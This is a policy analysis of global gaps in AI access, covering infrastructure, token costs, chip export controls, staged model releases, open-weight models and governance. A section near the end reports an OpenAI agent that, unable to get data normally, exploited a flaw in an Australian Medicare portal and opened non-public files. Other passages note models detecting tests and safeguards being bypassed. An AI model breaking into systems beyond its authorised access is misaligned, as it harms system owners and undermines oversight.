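The figures behind this calculation are not fully comparable. The internet data are from 2024 and cover people of all ages, while the AI figures cover those aged 15 to 64. The skills data originally covered only internet users. Microsoft has probably converted them to a share of the whole population, since its chart starts from a population of 100%. If it hasn't, only about 32% of people in the South have the skills, and they use AI slightly more often than skilled people in the North (49% against 44%).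 Differences in infrastructure and training would then explain the whole gap.

People can also use AI without meeting every condition in the table. Someone without electricity at home can charge a phone at a shop, and someone with poor digital skills can still speak to a chatbot. But a household with an electricity connection may lose power every day. Microsoft blames a lack of *reliable* electricity for low use, but its figure measures only access. The table also has no row for devices, although the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone.

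### People and firms that could use AI but don't

The World Bank finds that fewer jobs in developing countries involve tasks AI can help with, but that this explains only part of their lag in using AI. Firms that don't use AI mainly blame a lack of knowledge and high costs. Government agencies in developing countries say the main obstacles are a lack of skills and poor internet connections in public-facing services, and poor data in their internal work.

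Some firms in poorer countries have adopted AI quickly. In Nigeria, formal businesses use it at rates comparable to those in the United States, according to Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026). Most Nigerians work outside formal businesses, so use across the whole population could still be low. Nairametrics also cites a report by Google and the polling firm Ipsos that put Nigeria's adoption rate well above a global average of 62%. That average is too high to describe the whole world's population, so the survey probably covered people who were already online.

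These results support the view that many Nigerians with the means to use AI do so, but they show little about how deeply they use it. The World Bank finds that the gaps between countries, and between small and large firms, are wider for more complex kinds of AI adoption.

Lack of skill can also be a reason to use AI. People in the Global South use it relatively more to learn and gain new skills, while people in the Global North mostly use it to look up information and recommendations, according to EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

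### What a subscription costs

The World Bank classes a country as low-income if its average income is below roughly $1,100 a year, or $92 a month. A ChatGPT Plus subscription, at $20 a month, would take about 22% of that. By the GDP figures Misra and colleagues used, it would take about 5% of average monthly income in Jordan and 0.7% in Japan. GDP per person is usually higher than a typical worker's take-home pay, so the subscription would probably take a larger share of that pay in all three cases.

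The subscription price probably has little effect on the number of users, because the main chatbots have free versions and Microsoft counts anyone who has visited a chatbot as a user. The cost of phones and mobile data is more likely to keep people from using chatbots at all. The subscription price has more effect on how much people can do with them, since free versions usually have tighter limits and less access to the strongest models.

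The price of using an AI model of a given ability has fallen fast. According to Stanford's AI Index, a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of more than 99%. A service that answers farmers' simple questions can therefore become affordable within a couple of years, even if their incomes don't rise.

The newest agents are still expensive, because the cost of a task depends on the number of tokens as well as the price of each one. An agent that works through many steps uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers once. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a task takes 100 times as many, the task costs ten times as much. (These numbers are invented.)

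Claude Code cost He and colleagues' company $856 a month per developer, which is more than nine months' average income for someone at the low-income threshold. A firm in a poor country that wants to work the same way has to pay a similar bill out of much lower revenue.

People with little money therefore get cheaper access to the AI abilities of a year or two ago, but still can't afford intensive use of the newest ones. That delay hardly matters for translating a form, but a programmer who competes with foreign firms for the same contracts could lose work because of it.

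Open-weight models may shorten the delay. In Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*, Microsoft describes them as a way to make AI easier to access and to adapt it to particular languages. However, the World Bank finds that the share of open models among notable new ones has fallen steadily since 2020.

### Why small languages get worse and more expensive AI

Developers train AI models mostly on text in a few languages. A model can use some of what it learned in English, such as the rules of arithmetic, when it works in another language, but it can't learn the names of local crops or the usual wording of a court form that way. Developers also have fewer test questions in small languages and fewer people who can rate the answers, so they are less likely to notice mistakes.

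The extra cost comes from how software divides text into tokens. A common method starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large sample. Frequent English words end up as one token each, while words in a language that is rare in the sample stay split into several tokens.

A language's script can also increase the number of tokens its text requires. The standard text encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a character in the Ge'ez script, which Amharic and Tigrinya use. The Amharic word for hospital, ሆስፒታል, has five characters, so software that doesn't combine the script's bytes into longer tokens would split it into 15 tokens, while the English word usually takes one. Newer models combine bytes for more scripts, so this example is close to the worst case.

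Customers who pay by the token pay more for the same text in a language that needs more tokens. Less of that text also fits into what a model can read at once. A school in Ethiopia could therefore pay several times as much as one in England for the same lesson, and get worse answers.

Average scores can hide differences between languages. Microsoft uses MMMLU, a test with the same knowledge questions in 14 languages, and its chart shows the average score getting closer to the English score since 2024. The 14 include Swahili and Yoruba, but most are languages with a lot of written text, such as Spanish, Chinese and French. Amharic and Tigrinya are not in the test, so the average doesn't show how well AI works in them.

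### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan are Microsoft's main evidence that people use AI more when it works better in their language. ChatGPT use surged in South Korea after August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean. The country's AI user share rose by about five percentage points in the second half of that year and by another 6.4 points in the first quarter of 2026.

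Japan's share rose by 3.4 points in the same quarter. That was about 2.3 times the global gain of 1.5 points, though Microsoft calls it more than three times the global pace. EFE reports that Japan gained another 2.2 points in the next quarter, the largest relative increase of any country.

Models have improved in Japanese. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, while GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. On a harder version, GPT-5 scored 87% in one language and 85% in the other. Microsoft's text lists the higher score for Japanese, but its chart seems to show it for English. Microsoft also reports that accuracy on Japanese professional examinations rose from about 51% to over 90%, though the studies it cites cover different examinations.

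The timing of these improvements doesn't closely match the rise in use. By August 2024 the gap on MMLU had fallen from 20 points to nine, but Japan's AI user share was still only 16.7% in the first half of 2025. People may have needed time to notice the improvement, or models may have become useful for ordinary work only once they were nearly as good in Japanese as in English. Something else may also have increased use.

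In its January report, Microsoft links South Korea's rise to better models, government policy and the viral popularity of AI-generated images. OpenAI's image generator came out in March 2025, months before GPT-5, but people who first tried ChatGPT for the pictures may have kept using it. In Japan, new national policies that took effect during the period of fast growth may have contributed. Digital Today adds infrastructure and consumer acceptance to Microsoft's explanations for growth in Asia.

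Other countries provide a rough check on the language explanation, and the evidence is mixed. Of the 15 economies where the AI user share grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, 12 are in Asia, which fits. But El Salvador is also among the 15, with growth of 26%, even though models were already good at Spanish. Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba are all in the MMMLU test, but none of the 15 has any of them as a main language.

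This pattern is consistent with language being one of several conditions for use. Almost everyone in South Korea and Japan has electricity and a fast connection, so models that got better at Korean and Japanese could gain users there immediately. People who are offline can't use a model even if it gets better at Yoruba. A stronger test would compare countries with similar internet access and policies while models improved much more in one country's language than in another's. Microsoft has not published such a comparison.

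### Small AI

The World Bank advises starting with tools that depend on fewer of these conditions. Its *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) describes "small AI" as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. One example is crop advice by voice call to a basic phone, for farmers who cannot read or cannot afford a smartphone. The computing can happen elsewhere, so the farmer doesn't need an internet connection.

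The World Bank recommends that countries first adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local languages, institutions and data, and only later try to build frontier models. Each stage needs more money, skill and infrastructure than the one before. The World Bank expects adaptation to bring the largest benefits, because a tool trained in rich countries may give advice that doesn't suit local conditions. It considers building frontier models unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future.

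Many of the gains so far come from *predictive AI*, which estimates a quantity or category, such as tomorrow's rainfall or whether a scan shows disease. These systems are often much cheaper to run than a general-purpose chatbot. The World Bank mentions medical screening and weather forecasts for farmers, and also finds that AI tutoring has improved learning in several countries.

World Bank researchers tested a tutoring programme in a randomised trial in Nigeria in 2024. For six weeks, teachers guided secondary-school pupils in using Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, during after-school English sessions. Their English scores were then 0.23 standard deviations higher than those of pupils outside the programme, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Pupils who already had better marks gained more.

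This is a useful result for such a short programme, but part of the gain may come from additional supervised study, because the other pupils had no extra English sessions. The researchers equated the overall gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a comparison that depends on how little pupils there usually learn in a year. The programme also needed school computers and an internet connection, so it is better evidence for adopting an existing chatbot than for tools that work without them.

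Most projects have much weaker evidence. The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Few health projects have been evaluated well enough to justify large-scale use. In Bangladesh, algorithms that used mobile-phone data to identify poor people for assistance had serious shortcomings, so the World Bank does not yet consider them a solution.

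### Whether small tools leave the larger gap

Small AI could do everything the World Bank hopes for and still leave poorer countries far behind in advanced programming and science. Better forecasts may help farmers harvest more, but local software firms would still lack coding agents, and universities would still lack the budget for them. In its test on open mathematical questions, Epoch AI allowed each model $300 per problem. That is more than three months' average income in a country at the low-income threshold, and a single attempt would probably fail.

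Akua Gyekye, Microsoft's head of government affairs for Africa, warns that the continent could end up mainly using AI that others build. Nairametrics also cites a Nigerian report that predicts permanent dependence on foreign technology unless the country invests much more in its own models, data and computing. Microsoft sells cloud computing and training to governments, so it benefits if they act on Gyekye's warning. But the World Bank also treats dependence on a few suppliers as a risk.

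The strongest reply is that adapting a model can build the skills that harder work requires, because someone has to collect local data, test the model, and find and correct its errors. Many middle-income countries seem to have people who can do this, since the World Bank finds that their AI-related activity on GitHub is only slightly below that of high-income countries. They also accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

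The reply is weaker for low-income countries, which account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use. Projects for their languages are also small. LINGUA Africa, whose backers include Microsoft, Google.org and the Gates Foundation, has $5.5 million for a continent with well over a thousand languages, or less than $5,500 per language. Its organisers will presumably concentrate on a few languages, and speakers of the others will have to wait or use AI in a second language.

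## Who builds the strongest systems and who may use them

American and Chinese companies build almost all the leading AI models, using chips that depend on a handful of firms. Even people with electricity, a good internet connection and money for a subscription can use a frontier model only if its developer offers it to them. In June 2026 the US government also began to decide who could use some models. Once a model is on general sale, access usually depends more on what customers pay than on where they live. The main exception is countries that American developers don't serve, such as China. A few models are not on general release because their hacking abilities seem too dangerous.

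### From chip designs to models

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print circuit patterns on silicon using extreme ultraviolet light. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent the computing power to AI developers, who use it to train and run their models.

The table combines figures from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with some from the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, which News Ghana summarises.

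| Step | Concentration |
|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia: at least 80% (Panel) or 70–95% (World Bank) |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML: at least 80% |
| Production of the most advanced chips | TSMC: at least 80% |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Three largest companies: over 60% |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google and Microsoft: about two-thirds |
| Data-centre capacity for rent, June 2025 | High-income countries 77%, upper-middle 18%, lower-middle 5%, low-income under 0.1% |
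| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | United States 75%, China 15%, all others 10% |
| Notable new AI models, 2025 | United States 59, China 35, all others 13 |
| Models sold through an API | Three largest companies: over 60% |

A country that succeeds at one step of the chain still depends on the others. If it designed an excellent chip, it would still need TSMC or one of a few rivals to make it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* calls such concentration along the whole chain unusual, according to Financial Express, because with many earlier technologies only part of the chain was so concentrated.

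Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, so they make most decisions about safeguards and release. By November 2026, the three highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's index were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, as Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) reports. All three companies are American.

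### What the counts miss

The 75% figure covers only known clusters, so it leaves out any that a company or an army keeps secret. It also counts machines by location, which can be far from the people who use them. The United States has about 140 times as much of this computing power per person as the rest of the world outside China, but people in Brazil and Kenya use some of it to answer their questions.

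Sales figures can be even more misleading. Nvidia booked 22% of its revenue in Singapore, but only about 1% of the chips stayed there, according to 2025 statistics in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister says most chips recorded as sales to the country go straight elsewhere.

The World Bank's figures on data centres cover *co-location* centres, where customers rent space for their own machines. They leave out the centres that the largest technology companies build for themselves, and much of the computing they count is ordinary work, such as storing files and running websites. But the gap between rich and poor countries is too large for this definition to explain. The United States has 200 times as many servers per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as a typical low-income one.

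Counts of notable models give the same weight to a frontier model and a small specialised one, and they depend on the period they cover. The World Bank says high-income countries account for 87% of notable models. In the Panel's count for 2025, 35 of the 107 models came from China, which was upper-middle-income at the time, so the high-income share was at most 67%. The World Bank probably used older or cumulative data, which would leave out much of China's recent progress.

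### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It loosened the restrictions in January 2026 and tightened them again in November.

In January the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began judging applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 is roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which stayed off limits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers. Saif Khan, a former White House official, estimated that this would allow about two million chips. The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* quotes him as saying that a typical American frontier AI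 company owned about that much computing power.

Far fewer chips arrived, partly because the Chinese government wants its companies to buy domestic ones. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that in November about 600,000 H200s, or 30% of Khan's figure, were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China.

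Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries. A BIS rule announced on 16 November is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and some other countries. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

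That is less than 0.04% of Khan's two million. It is enough to run a large model for many customers, but far too little to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company might try to stay below it by renting from several unconnected sites.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters report the shipments. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects the rule to affect anyone else in Singapore who wants to own chips, including research institutes and government AI projects. He told CNA, in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, that firms renting from an American cloud company would notice it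 less.

The rule therefore makes little difference to a Brazilian who wants to use a chatbot, but it will make it harder for a Brazilian university to get its own machines for training or running large models. The university may end up renting from an American company instead.

The rule took effect on 19 November, but its details may still change because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues New Export Controls Targeting Remote Access* (2026). BIS also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited chip exports to most countries but never came into force in practice. China has promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

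### Countries that developers don't serve

American developers decide which countries to offer their models in. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China, and OpenAI does not permit access from Russia. Sanctions rule out some countries, and developers decide on others themselves for security, legal or business reasons.

A developer can check a customer's internet address, phone number and payment card. Individuals often get around these checks with a VPN, but a company that needs a contract, an invoice and a reliable service can't easily do the same.

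These restrictions account for very little of the low AI use in most poor countries. Anthropic's usage data include Kenya and Tanzania, and OpenAI's include Pakistan and Morocco, so people in those countries can get accounts.

### Staged release: GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

In a *staged release*, a developer first gives a new model, or its most dangerous functions, to a few trusted customers, then widens access as it becomes more confident in the safeguards. In 2026 the main concern was hacking, because a model can find security flaws for attackers as well as for the people who fix them.

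OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A day later it began giving access to Business customers and to subscribers on its $100 and $200 Pro plans, as Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. The rollout was gradual, and many paying customers complained that they were still waiting. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of security specialists, according to Newsbricks' *GPT-6 Astra Delayed as Jensen Huang Declares AGI Has arrived*.

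Most of the remaining differences in access depended on price. According to Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*, OpenAI initially excluded people on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. Plus subscribers could use Astra only in OpenAI's work and coding tools, with an estimated 5 to 45 messages every five hours. Subscribers to the $200 plan got 100 to 900.

These limits are the same in every country OpenAI serves, but they affect people in poor countries much more. The $100 plan costs more than the average monthly income in a country at the World Bank's low-income threshold.

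Google likewise released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September only to cybersecurity specialists in its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vetted each organisation, limited access to approved teams and forbade them to share or resell it. The company was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for pre-release access to powerful models, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*.

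Thirteen days later, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access to Argon for developers, companies, scientists and consumers. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad called this a worldwide release in *جوجل تطلق Gemini 4 Argon عالميا*, but using Argon in the Gemini app required a paid plan, starting at about $20 a month.

Ordinary subscribers waited only thirteen days for Argon, but that was about a quarter of its time as Google's current model. Google announced Argon seven weeks before replacing it in the app with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

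Neither company seems to have varied its release dates across the countries it serves. The trusted groups that got access first may have been mostly American, which would have given American organisations a head start in fixing their own software. But for most users, access to Astra and Argon varied by type of customer and by price.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government made the clearest attempt to limit access to a model by nationality. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but more safeguards. For example, it passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8.

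At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that the demonstration the company reviewed revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

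Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. Many requests come through the API from other companies' software, and the person behind a request may be a foreign employee in an American office. Under US export law, giving that employee access to controlled technology can count as an export.

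A programmer in Lagos and one in Chicago therefore lost access to Fable 5 on the same day and could get it back from 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. Access to Mythos 5 differed by country. On 26 June the government eased the restrictions for some American companies and agencies. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that when the controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a vetted set of American organisations. At least at first, a foreign bank could not use it even if it had the same security problems as an American one.

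The order affected other developers too. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI, at the government's request, initially limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners the administration had approved. They also note that lawyers have questioned whether export controls can legally regulate access to AI models. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, but it showed foreign customers that they could lose access to a closed model within hours because of a decision they had no say in.

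### Open-weight models and DeepSeek

People who can't use a closed model, or don't want to depend on one, can use open-weight models instead. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these trail the best closed models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the lag at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, and runs a free chatbot. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* gives Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025: 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. People in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft attributes this partly to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which promotes DeepSeek and builds it into services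 in African markets.

The 89% figure is almost certainly too high because Microsoft's list of AI tools left out Doubao. Microsoft's data on Russia are also poor. The African comparison is relative, so it doesn't show how many Africans use DeepSeek. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek and has a commercial reason to present it to Western governments as a geopolitical threat. But the general pattern is probably right, since people in China, Cuba and Russia have fewer American chatbots to choose from.

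These figures are weak evidence of how many organisations run open-weight models themselves, because most of DeepSeek's users probably type questions into its free chatbot. They depend on the company's servers, just as ChatGPT users depend on OpenAI's, and DeepSeek could close the service, limit it or start charging. The chatbot's spread shows how much people value a free product that is available in their country.

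### Why a short lag does not make access equal

The length of software task that the best models can finish has recently doubled about every four months. If open-weight models follow the same trend four months behind, they can complete tasks only about half as long as the best closed models can at any given time. With a seven-month lag, the tasks would be about a third as long. This gap hardly matters for translating letters or answering customers' questions, but it matters much more to a programmer who wants an agent to do a day's work unsupervised.

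The lag can also be longer than it looks, because outsiders can compare only the models they can test, and developers often have stronger ones they haven't released. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, for example, came from an unreleased model.

Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. The DeepSeek model that became famous in January 2025 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone need five chips, and the text being processed needs more memory. In practice an organisation would probably buy a server with eight chips. Smaller open-weight models can run on a laptop, but they are further behind the strongest systems.

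At an illustrative price of $300,000 and a life of four years, the server would cost $6,250 a month before electricity, repairs and staff. The firm of fifteen programmers from the start of this account could buy everyone a $20 subscription for $300 a month, about a twentieth of that. If its programmers used agents as heavily as those at the company that He and colleagues studied, they would spend about $12,800 a month on Claude Code, roughly twice the monthly cost of the server. But one server might not keep up with fifteen people's agents, and the firm would be using a weaker model.

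Someone also has to install the model, keep the machine secure, connect it to the firm's tools and fix it when it fails, even at night. Every few months a better open-weight model comes out, and they have to test whether it works as well in the local language and with the firm's data. At a large bank or university the same work serves many users, while at a small firm it usually serves only a few.

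Many organisations avoid most of this by renting an open-weight model from a hosting company. This is the best argument that open weights make access more equal, because several hosts can offer the same model. Competition keeps prices down, and a customer can move if one host raises its price or leaves the country. The customer still needs an internet connection and a way to pay, and the host still needs chips. In Brazil or Malaysia, a local host now needs a US licence for new advanced chips, but an American-owned host may not need one.

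Open weights are most useful to organizations that have technical skill but lack permission, such as a Russian software company or a hospital that may not send patient records abroad. They are much less useful to people who lack money, electricity or training.

### Weights that nobody can withdraw or safeguard

Once someone has downloaded a model, they can keep using it even if the developer changes its prices, goes bankrupt or receives an order from its government. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the June order could not have stopped people who already had a copy from using it.

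But that would also have included anyone who wanted to misuse it. When a closed model has a dangerous flaw, its developer can change the safeguards, block an account or switch the model off. The Panel describes a closed developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient". It rates that ability as "almost none" for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards with further training and the developer can't see what they do with the model.

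The lag also limits how long staged release can protect anyone. If open-weight models reach a given level of hacking ability four to seven months after closed ones, specialists with early access have about that long to repair vulnerable software before attackers can use a similar model without restrictions. Argon's restricted access lasted 13 days, a small part of that time. The public may have to wait for open-weight models to match functions that developers never release generally, such as Astra's strongest hacking tools.

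Open-weight models could bring poorer countries both large benefits and serious risks. These countries have the least influence over the companies and governments that can withdraw a closed model, so they benefit from having one that nobody can take away. But they also tend to have fewer specialists to repair software and respond to attacks. The Panel adds that current models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and that safeguards may miss local forms of crime, such as a mobile-money scam in an East African language. Open weights would let local developers build better safeguards for these cases, but the developers couldn't force criminals to use them.

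The protection against withdrawal also weakens over time. A developer can't withdraw a model it has already published, but it can stop publishing new ones. Its users would keep a working copy, but that copy would become outdated. On recent trends, the best closed models could handle tasks about eight times as long a year later.

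## What the pattern means for governance

Most governments can't build or inspect the AI systems that affect their citizens, and they have little influence over the companies that make them. A common argument about what follows from this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems gain abilities faster than governments can write rules.
2. Only a few companies and governments can examine the strongest models.
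3. These models can harm countries that don't build them and hardly use them.
4. Most governments therefore bear risks that they can't assess.

The evidence supports the argument, though each premise is somewhat too broad. These governments can still protect themselves against some risks without assessing the AI model involved.

### How quickly governments can act

At the recent rate, the length of software tasks that the best models can finish grows about eightfold a year. In July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that his government would try to legislate national AI standards. The bill is due in parliament in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. If it becomes law in the middle of that year, models may by then handle tasks about eight times as long as they could when he confirmed the plan.

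Governments can act much faster by issuing orders, as the United States did when it suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, but the evidence they act on may be disputed.

How fast a rule goes out of date depends on what it regulates. A law that required a minimum score on a named coding test would have gone out of date quickly, since even SWE-bench Pro stayed useful for only a few months. A duty to report when an AI agent breaks into someone's computer would be as useful for next year's models as for this year's.

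More than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines already exist worldwide, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026), but they are inconsistent, and few people have tested whether they work.

### The evidence dilemma

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before making decisions with large consequences, but by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to act.

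For example, Hong and colleagues ran a trial in which beginners used AI in a biology laboratory. A government that waited for the results would have learned about models that developers had already replaced, and still couldn't have told whether those models helped beginners a lot or not at all. A new trial with today's models would also be out of date by the time it ended. The Panel adds that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so even new results can mislead.

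Acting early has costs too. In an invented example, a rule costs $10 million a year and would prevent a $1 billion accident. The rule is worth having if the chance of the accident is above 1% a year. Experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, and better evidence will take two years, so the government has to decide without it. Waiting makes more sense when the rule is expensive and people could repair the harm afterwards. It makes much less sense for a cheap rule such as a duty to report incidents, which also produces evidence for later decisions.

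The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests tracking how systems behave after release, through incident reports and anonymised usage data, and testing agents in working software environments instead of with fixed questions. Both would shorten the delay, but few organisations have invested enough to build such tests.

### Who can examine a model

To examine a closed model, a government needs skilled staff, computing power and the developer's cooperation. The Panel finds that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some methods look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but outsiders can use them on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than usual.

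The premise is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware and skill can examine. It also matters less if countries share test results. Most countries accept foreign safety certificates for aircraft instead of testing each type themselves, and a small country could similarly rely on a trusted foreign institute to test a model's hacking ability. It would still need its own tests for local languages and local kinds of fraud. The foreign institute would also have to be free to share its findings, which a developer might not allow.

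The Panel, citing the UN Conference on Trade and Development, reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, do not take part in the main discussions of AI governance. That is about 61% of the UN's 193 members. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

The count of 118 dates from 2024 and covers seven initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The UN has since started its own talks, open to all its members, so fewer countries are now formally left out. But a delegation without anyone who can question a company's test results will still have little influence.

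### The breach of an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When it couldn't get the data in the normal way, it found a security flaw in a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Albanese called the direct consequences minor.

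Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents the government gave parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

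About 92 days passed between the breach and the day Albanese's office learned of it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia, and the Australian government then took nine days to inform his office. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) carried his first public account later that month. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI has since disclosed improper activity by its models on several state government services too.

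Many Australians use AI, but this could have happened even if nobody there used an OpenAI product. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and it needed only a government website with a flaw. A country where 5% of people use AI is exposed in the same way if its health ministry has a website. It would have fewer systems online, but probably also fewer people who could confirm such a report within five days.

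One minor breach is weak evidence of how much harm AI could do in such countries. The Panel gives a far more serious example: people have manipulated images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South into sexual deepfakes. The children did not need to use AI to become victims, but the people who made the images did use it, so this case does not show that AI can harm people in a country where almost nobody uses it.

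The Australian case is also evidence that governments bear risks they can't assess. Services Australia has a 24-hour security centre, yet the government learned of the breach from OpenAI, which had the records of its agent's actions.

### What a reporting law would change

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, while the existing AI Safety Institute would assess models independently. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six duties under consideration:

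- keep safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government promptly of incidents
- allow independent assessments of models
- publish a safety framework
- respond to changes in standards and rules

The Australian review asks officials to consider reporting requirements but sets no rule or start date. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) describes this more accurately than Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, which presents the reporting duty as if it already applied. For now, companies decide whether to disclose such incidents, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law.

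With a deadline of 72 hours from discovery, Australia would have received the news by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed. To do that, a law would have to make companies monitor their agents during training and testing.

The Australian Federal Police has received no formal report of a crime, so it has not opened a criminal investigation. The review suggests a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked who will do the independent testing and how the government will know the testers are competent. Australia is a rich country with an AI safety institute, so this will be harder for most other countries to work out.

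### Which states can pull which lever

Governments can intervene at five stages, from chip manufacturing to the use of finished systems. The table lists the main policy tool at each stage and the states that can use it.

| Stage | What a government can do | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse or limit exports | Mainly the United States, with the Netherlands and Taiwan for machines and manufacturing |
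| Training | Require security, monitoring and incident reports | Mainly the United States and China, and countries that host large data centres |
| Release | Demand tests, delay a model or withdraw it | The United States and China for their own companies, the EU for models sold there |
| Access | Decide whom a company may serve, or block a service at home | The United States and China over supply, every country over its own market |
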